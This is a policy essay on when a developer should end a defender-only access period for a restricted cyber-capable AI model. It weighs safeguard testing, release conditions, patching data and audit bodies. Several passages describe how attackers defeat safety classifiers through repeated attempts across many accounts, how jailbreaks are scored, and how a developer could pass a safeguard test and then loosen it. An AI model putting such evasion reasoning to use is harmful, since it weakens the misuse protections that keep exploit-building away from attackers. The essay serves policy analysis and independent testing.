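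Missed misuse is harder to measure because attackers can try again. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has about a 10 per cent chance, but an attacker with ten accounts still has a 63 per cent chance. Real attackers also learn from each refusal. The tester should therefore attack the whole system, including its account controls, and report how many hours, accounts and dollars a successful misuse takes.

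Government institutes can do this testing. Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In earlier work, testers from CAISI and AISI found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers both before and after models were released, so passing one test before launch is not enough. For each round of testing, the institute could publish the two error rates, the effort its testers spent and the version they tested, while keeping private the techniques that got past the safeguards.

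### A developer that marks its own work

On 9 June, Anthropic itself decided that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, although it stood to gain from releasing the model. The company was then worth $965 billion and was racing OpenAI to go public, and the South China Morning Post noted that a wider release could help it keep its momentum. Some security executives were unconvinced. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, said attackers would go straight for the capability itself. Rubin offered no test results, though, and Illumio sells protection against attacks.

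There is also evidence that Anthropic did not base every decision on revenue. It accepted a wide safety margin that annoyed customers, and a 30-day data retention rule that it says has real drawbacks. The commercial pressure may grow when a developer considers releasing the cyber capability itself, because it will then have to loosen the safeguards that Fable 5 relied on.

A developer in a hurry could give outside testers only a few days, or train its classifiers on the techniques the testers plan to use. It could also pass a test with strict settings and loosen them a month later, when customers complain. An independent tester can prevent the first two problems by setting its own schedule and keeping its techniques secret until the test is over. It can catch loosened settings only by repeating the test at unannounced times on the version that customers use.

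The developer could also describe a serious jailbreak as a minor one. In June there was no agreed scale for judging this, so Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond what other available tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
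- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same. The scale would make disagreements like the one in June easier to settle, as long as someone other than the developer assigns the scores.

The first criterion also ties safeguards to parity. A jailbreak that lets a beginner build exploits is serious while no open-weight model offers the same help. Once people can download a model that does, the same jailbreak gets a lower severity score, even if the developer has not improved its safeguards. This is reasonable, because the jailbreak then adds less danger. But a developer that reports only the falling scores will seem to have improved its safeguards when it hasn't.

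### Demands that no safeguard can meet

Anthropic argued in June that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. The argument served Anthropic's interests, but it is sound if every current safeguard has narrow jailbreaks, as the company believes. In that case, a release condition that allowed no narrow jailbreaks would keep the model restricted indefinitely. Anyone who wanted to delay the release could also do so by finding one harmless jailbreak.

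The developer can avoid this by basing the condition on how severe a jailbreak is and how hard it is to find. It could promise to release the model once skilled independent testers have spent 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that works for many kinds of attack and unlocks capabilities well beyond those of public models. If they find one, the developer fixes it and the testers start again. They may keep finding new ones, so the condition also needs a limit on the number of rounds, after which the developer has to choose another way to widen access.

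Precision may be the harder requirement. Classifiers may never be able to tell a penetration tester from a criminal by their requests for exploits. If so, a developer that waits for safeguards precise enough to let any customer write exploits will wait forever. It would do better to make vetted access easy to get for everyone with a legitimate need. Anthropic still falls short of this because independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access.

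Vetted access can also stall. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Red Team Access within two weeks but warns that high demand is slowing reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. A developer that relies on vetting should publish how many applicants are waiting, how long they have waited and how many it has refused, so that outsiders can tell whether it is reviewing applicants carefully or effectively denying them access.

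A developer can also add a new requirement after meeting the old one. Glasswing's partners confirmed at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Yet when Anthropic launched a programme on 8 October to help defenders of infrastructure and open-source software, it wrote that cyber risk had not yet fallen sufficiently (Anthropic, 2026). That is a fair reason to help defenders more, but if a sufficient fall in risk became a condition for release, it would be as open-ended as "highly robust" was in June, and even perfect safeguards would not satisfy it.

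## Combining the conditions into one rule and checking it

A developer can't quietly add a requirement later if it publishes all of its conditions as one rule before the defender-only period starts. That rule has to combine conditions that fail in different ways:

| Condition | Can outsiders verify it? | How to game it | How it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Yes, with an ordinary account and published test requests | Release a blocked version, or restart the clock with each new model | Repeated extensions |
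| Parity with an open-weight model | Mostly, although the restricted model's scores come from the developer or a government institute | Choose the test after seeing the scores, or test the open-weight model badly | The developer compares it with its newest model, or open-weight developers stop trying |
| Critical flaws patched | Partly, because a random sample shows patches better than it shows installation | Lower the severity ratings, merge reports or search less | New flaws keep joining the list, and some devices can't take a patch |
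| Lower exploitability | Only with access to the model without its safeguards | Choose easy targets or a small budget | Some products never get updates, and new code brings new flaws |
| Safeguards ready | Partly, by attacking the version that customers use | Block all cyber work, or loosen the safeguards after the test | The developer demands safeguards with no jailbreaks at all |

Outsiders can check the date and parity conditions most easily, but neither measures whether defenders are ready. The patching and exploitability conditions do, but checking them requires a secret list or the restricted model itself.

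### Any one condition or all of them

Under the simplest combined rule, the period ends as soon as any one condition is met. If one of the conditions is a date, the release can't stall. But the period may end early, because anyone who wants a release can work on whichever condition is easiest to game. Under the opposite rule, the period ends only when every condition is met. This protects people for longer, and a single condition wrongly judged as met can't end the period on its own, but one stalled condition holds up the release.

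Some made-up numbers show how much the choice matters. Leave the date aside and suppose that each of the other four conditions has an 80 per cent chance of coming true within a year. Suppose also that each has a 10 per cent chance of looking true on day 90 when it isn't. If the four are independent, the chances are:

| Conditions needed for release | Enough come true within a year | Release on day 90 by mistake |
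|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 34% |
| Any two | 97% | 5% |
| Any three | 82% | 0.4% |
| All four | 41% | 0.01% |

Release conditions affect one another, so requiring two or three of them may be a worse compromise than it looks. For example, a stronger open-weight model brings parity but also helps defenders find more flaws, which lengthens the patching queue.

Counting how many conditions are met also treats them as interchangeable. Parity is a reason to release because waiting no longer holds back capable attackers, and patched flaws are a reason because defenders have finished. Either reason is enough. A rule that required both would keep the model restricted after defenders had finished if attackers hadn't caught up, even though that is the safest time to release it. Safeguards limit the damage after a release whichever side is ahead, so it makes more sense to require them along with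 either parity or patching, and to set a fallback date in case none of this happens.

### A default end date, with a condition for each step

A developer doesn't have to make every condition control the same release. It can match each one to the step whose risks it addresses:

| Condition | Step it opens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast that open-weight models will soon catch up | Wider vetted access | Outside defenders need a lead, and the developer can close their accounts |
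| Safeguards pass an independent test | Public release with dual-use cyber work blocked | The public gets the other abilities without the cyber capability |
| Parity at a stated cost, or patches on a target share of systems | Hosted general release with the cyber capability included | Attackers have caught up or defenders have finished |
| The default end date | The same hosted release, if neither has happened | The period can't stall |
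| The fixed test model fails against most current software | Publication of the weights | Anyone can then run the model without safeguards, and nobody can recall it |

The restriction ends on the default date unless somebody decides to extend it and gives reasons. Without that date, it would continue until somebody decided to end it.

The developer could allow itself one extension of 30 days, provided that it publishes evidence that attackers can't yet get an equivalent model at the stated cost and that defenders are installing patches fast enough for 30 days to matter. Commey's formula shows how much patching speed matters. If neither side has finished and attackers need four to seven months on average to find a substitute, defenders who need about five months have a 17 per cent chance of finishing first during the extension. For defenders who need two years, the chance is 4 per cent.

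A body that doesn't sell access to the model should decide on any further extension, for 30 days at a time, and publish its reasons each time. It could still renew the restriction for years, but outsiders could check whether the previous 30 days had achieved anything.

The rule sets no default date for publishing the weights because nobody can undo it. Publication may therefore stall, but a delay does less harm once any customer can use the hosted model.

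### What each rule would have done with Mythos Preview

When Glasswing began on 7 April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and it published an update after 45. It set no such deadline for release, and expected the work to continue "for many months". The table counts 7 April as day 0:

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 May | A 30-day period ends | Calculated |
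| 45 | 22 May | Maintainers have patched 97 of 1,596 reported open-source flaws | Recorded |
| 63 | 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with dual-use cyber work blocked | Recorded |
| 66 to 85 | 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 under a government order | Recorded |
| 90 | 6 July | A 90-day period ends | Calculated |
| 122 to 214 | 7 August to 7 November | An open-weight model reaches parity, at a lag of four to seven months | Projected |
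| About 150 | Around the start of September | GLM-5.3's weights are out, with parity at building exploits | Recorded |
| 168 | 22 September | The game's best window for two flaws ends | Calculated |
| 182 | 6 October | Vetted professionals can apply for three tiers of access | Recorded |
| 209 | 2 November | Maintainers have patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws | Recorded |

Suppose that ending the period means letting any customer use the hosted model with its cyber capability included. Different rules would have ended it at very different times:

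| Rule | End of the period |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 May |
| 90 days or any one condition, with Anthropic judging its own safeguards | 9 June |
| 90 days or any one condition, with independent judges | 6 July |
| 90 days by default, with one 30-day extension | 5 August |
| 168 days or parity at building exploits | Around the start of September |
| 168 days or parity at attacking a whole network | 22 September |
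| 168 days by default, with one 30-day extension and parity at attacking a whole network | 22 October |
| All conditions | Not by 2 November |

On 9 June, Anthropic judged Fable 5's safeguards robust enough, but those safeguards worked by blocking the cyber capability. Under a loosely worded rule, that judgement would have justified releasing the capability unblocked, which would have been perverse.

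Slow patching alone would have kept the period from ending under the last rule. Suppose Anthropic had closed its list on 22 May, at the total Coopersmith recorded, and promised release once maintainers had patched 90 per cent of it. Even if every patch Anthropic's dashboard had counted by 2 November fixed a flaw on that list, only 39 per cent of the list would have been patched. Counting unannounced patches and removing duplicate reports would raise that share, but it would have to more than double to reach 90 per cent. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports by November, so most of the delay came after they had replied.

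The exploitability condition couldn't have triggered any release, because showing that exploitability has fallen takes two measurements. The closest thing to a baseline is Irregular's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model broke 34 of 226 current targets.

In hindsight, 7 May looks much too early for a release. Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but maintainers of other open-source software had patched fewer than a hundred. A release on 6 July would also have given attackers a better model than any they could download, since the best open-weight models that month were at about the level of February's Opus 4.6. By late September, a capable attacker could download a model that was equally good at building exploits. The restriction then mostly affected opportunistic attackers and outside defenders, although it still withheld a better tool for attacking whole networks.

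A release in September would have carried a serious risk, because most of the reported flaws remained unpatched and any customer could have asked for an exploit. The developer could have reduced that risk by opening access in batches and closing suspicious accounts. One case can't show that five months is right for other models, and nobody could have known in April when GLM-5.3 would arrive.

The rule should say in advance whether the clock stops during a suspension like the one in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a government letter to one company required a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. If the clock had stopped for the 19 days until Fable 5 returned, the 90-day date would have moved to 25 July and the 168-day date to 11 October. Defenders who lose the model deserve that time back,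 but attackers keep working during a suspension. One solution is to count the lost days against the developer's single 30-day extension.

### Who can check

The developer knows the most, because it has the account records, the full list of flaws and the model without its safeguards. But it also has a financial interest in keeping access restricted. Glasswing's partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after using up their credits, and Commey adds that restricted access gives a company usage data and dependent customers. The developer also has an incentive to release the model, since a release can win it users while misuse harms other people.

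Even an openly announced change to the records can affect a deadline. Until its August update, Anthropic's dashboard gave the date each flaw was "Reported to tracker". It now gives a "Discovered or logged" date, which can be earlier. A rule that counted 90 days from the date on the page would then have set an earlier deadline for any flaw whose new date was earlier.

Outsiders can do some checking with published records alone. In September, VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8 per cent of Glasswing's findings had reached a maintainer. VulnCheck has a commercial interest, but anyone could repeat the calculation.

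Government institutes are better placed to test models. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reported in May that developers would regularly give CAISI pre-release versions. CAISI could therefore run the parity, exploitability and safeguard tests without relying on a developer's scores. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also ordered the June suspension, so political pressure could affect its findings. The UK's AISI could give a second opinion, but it may not know how American officials reach their decisions. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the secrecy of the review framework also leaves US allies guessing.

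According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework limits employees' access to a model during the government's 30-day review and requires high-security storage and detailed logs. An auditor could use the logs to check when a review began and ended, but not how well the later defender-only period was working. Nolan reports that the list of trusted partners is secret, so outsiders can't tell how many hospitals or utilities have access.

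A clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle receives reports from many companies, so it can notice when a developer leaves flaws out of its total. The executive order, as published in the Federal Register, also has the clearinghouse coordinate repairs and distribute patches, so if it certified that defenders had patched enough, it would be judging its own work. It also has no role in testing models.

An outside auditor can sample the secret list and confirm when partners received access. But the auditors that leading developers have agreed to hire by 31 December will depend on those developers for their fees. Lawmakers have proposed that CAISI license auditing organisations and that developers face a civil penalty of $1 million for each violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That penalty is small for a company worth hundreds of billions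 of dollars. The industry group NetChoice objected that such audits could expose trade secrets. The advocacy group ARI warned, about an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, that a private market of auditors would take years to set up.

None of these four can check all five conditions well. A government institute could run the tests, an auditor could sample the patches and confirm the dates, and the clearinghouse could supply totals for comparison. Each should be free to publish its results without the developer's approval, because otherwise the developer could hide results it dislikes.

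### A release memorandum

The people who make the final decision also have to record why they made it. Commey proposes a release memorandum that covers:

- the period over which the developer is judging the decision
- the groups that the decision affects
- each group's chance of having the capability, with and without a release
- the evidence on how readily each group turns access into harm or protection
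- the events that would reopen the decision

The third item can be short. Suppose that Anthropic had written a memorandum on 6 July and looked 90 days ahead. With the four-to-seven-month lag for capable attackers, and Commey's illustrative rate for outside defenders, it would have contained these figures:

| Group | Chance of finding a substitute within 90 days | Added by an immediate release |
|---|---|---|
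| Capable attackers | 34% to 52% | 48 to 66 points |
| Outside defenders | 16% | 84 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 points |

With the table, a reader could dispute particular numbers instead of arguing about openness in general. Someone who thought criminal groups would need a year to get GLM-5.3 working could enter a lower rate and see how much changed. The table doesn't settle the decision, because it leaves out how much harm or protection each group would produce.

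The developer can't supply all the evidence, and Commey assigns different parts of it to different organisations. Cloud providers can see how often people evade account controls and how often a model refuses legitimate requests for help with incident response. Software maintainers know how long they take to produce a tested patch once they have access, and regulators can collect data on attacks across borders. The memorandum could also tie the length of the defender-only period to practical milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that can't install patches on their own.

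Four events would reopen the decision before the next generation of models: the release of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that people have removed safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised patches. Something similar to each happened within seven months of Glasswing's launch. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and GLM-5.3 followed. In July, AISI put the cost of a long attack run with DeepSeek V4-Pro at a small fraction of the cost with closed models. Testers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic had not promised patches, but only 12 per cent of the reported open-source flaws were patched, which would have disappointed most people who expected them to be fixed.

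The new decision can go either way after a reopening event. Foreign weights are usually a reason to release, because the restriction then denies attackers less. A new jailbreak of the developer's own hosted model is a reason to tighten controls. Missing patches could mean that defenders need more time or that more time isn't helping, so the reviewers need to know why the patches are missing.

Commey's deadline, the next model generation, also leaves little time. Mythos Preview had a successor after 63 days, so a review that began in the second month could have ended too late. A developer could instead promise to publish a new decision within a set period, for example 14 days, of any of the four events, and state in advance how big a fall in cost counts as large. The memorandum would still need a default end date, because a developer can review a restriction repeatedly without ever lifting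 it.

### Proposals for phased release

Most policy proposals give more detail on who should get a model first than on when everyone else should get it. Even the argument over Executive Order 14409 concerned only the length of the government's own review, which some industry officials wanted to limit to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

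BSA, a software industry trade group, wants governments to support a voluntary phased rollout. Its paper *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* calls for a single process with defined roles and criteria instead of case-by-case decisions, and wants that process to be transparent and consistent across countries. BSA wants trusted defenders to find and patch critical vulnerabilities before a public release, which amounts to a patching condition. But the paper doesn't define "critical", set a share of flaws to patch or give a latest date for release. Software companies would probably be among the first to get access, so they may feel less urgency to end the period than the organisations still waiting.

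*Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes three levels of access. Promote Access spreads lower-risk capabilities widely, Manage Access gives certain defenders priority for medium-risk ones, and Deny by Default limits the most dangerous to a select few. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* lists five steps for choosing and applying a level. The developer assesses the model, sets a goal, selects defenders by their importance and their ability to use the model securely, picks the approach and puts it into practice. None of these steps requires the developer to move a model to a freer level later. A developer could add that requirement by repeating the assessment every 90 days, since a capability becomes less risky to release once attackers can get it elsewhere.

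The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described staged deployment in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), two months before Glasswing. Under this approach, a developer starts with vetted security professionals and widens access "as controls are validated". This is a safeguard condition without a pass mark or date. The Forum warns that safeguards can weaken as attackers learn new techniques. It also acknowledges that people can fake credentials and that small organisations may be unable to meet strict entry requirements.

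The same report contains two better starting points for an ending condition, although Amazon and Meta wrote them as reasons to add safeguards. Amazon's threshold for dangerous cyber capability counts only the help a model gives beyond what public tools already offer. This makes it a parity condition, because a restricted model would fall below the threshold once an open-weight model matched its capabilities. One of Meta's thresholds covers a model that can find and exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-protected software before defenders can find and patch them. The same model would no longer cross that threshold if defenders became fast enough. A developer could promise to lift a restriction when its model falls below the threshold that justified the restriction, as long as someone other than the developer measures whether it has.

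*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would each strengthen government control by letting the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. Both that bill and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is longer than any defender-only period considered here except Commey's 1.72 years.

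Approval before release could make the government's part of the decision more predictable than it was in June, especially if the regulator published its standard and had to answer by a deadline. But even with approval, a developer could go on selling restricted access for years, so a licensing law would still need a separate rule for ending the defender-only period.
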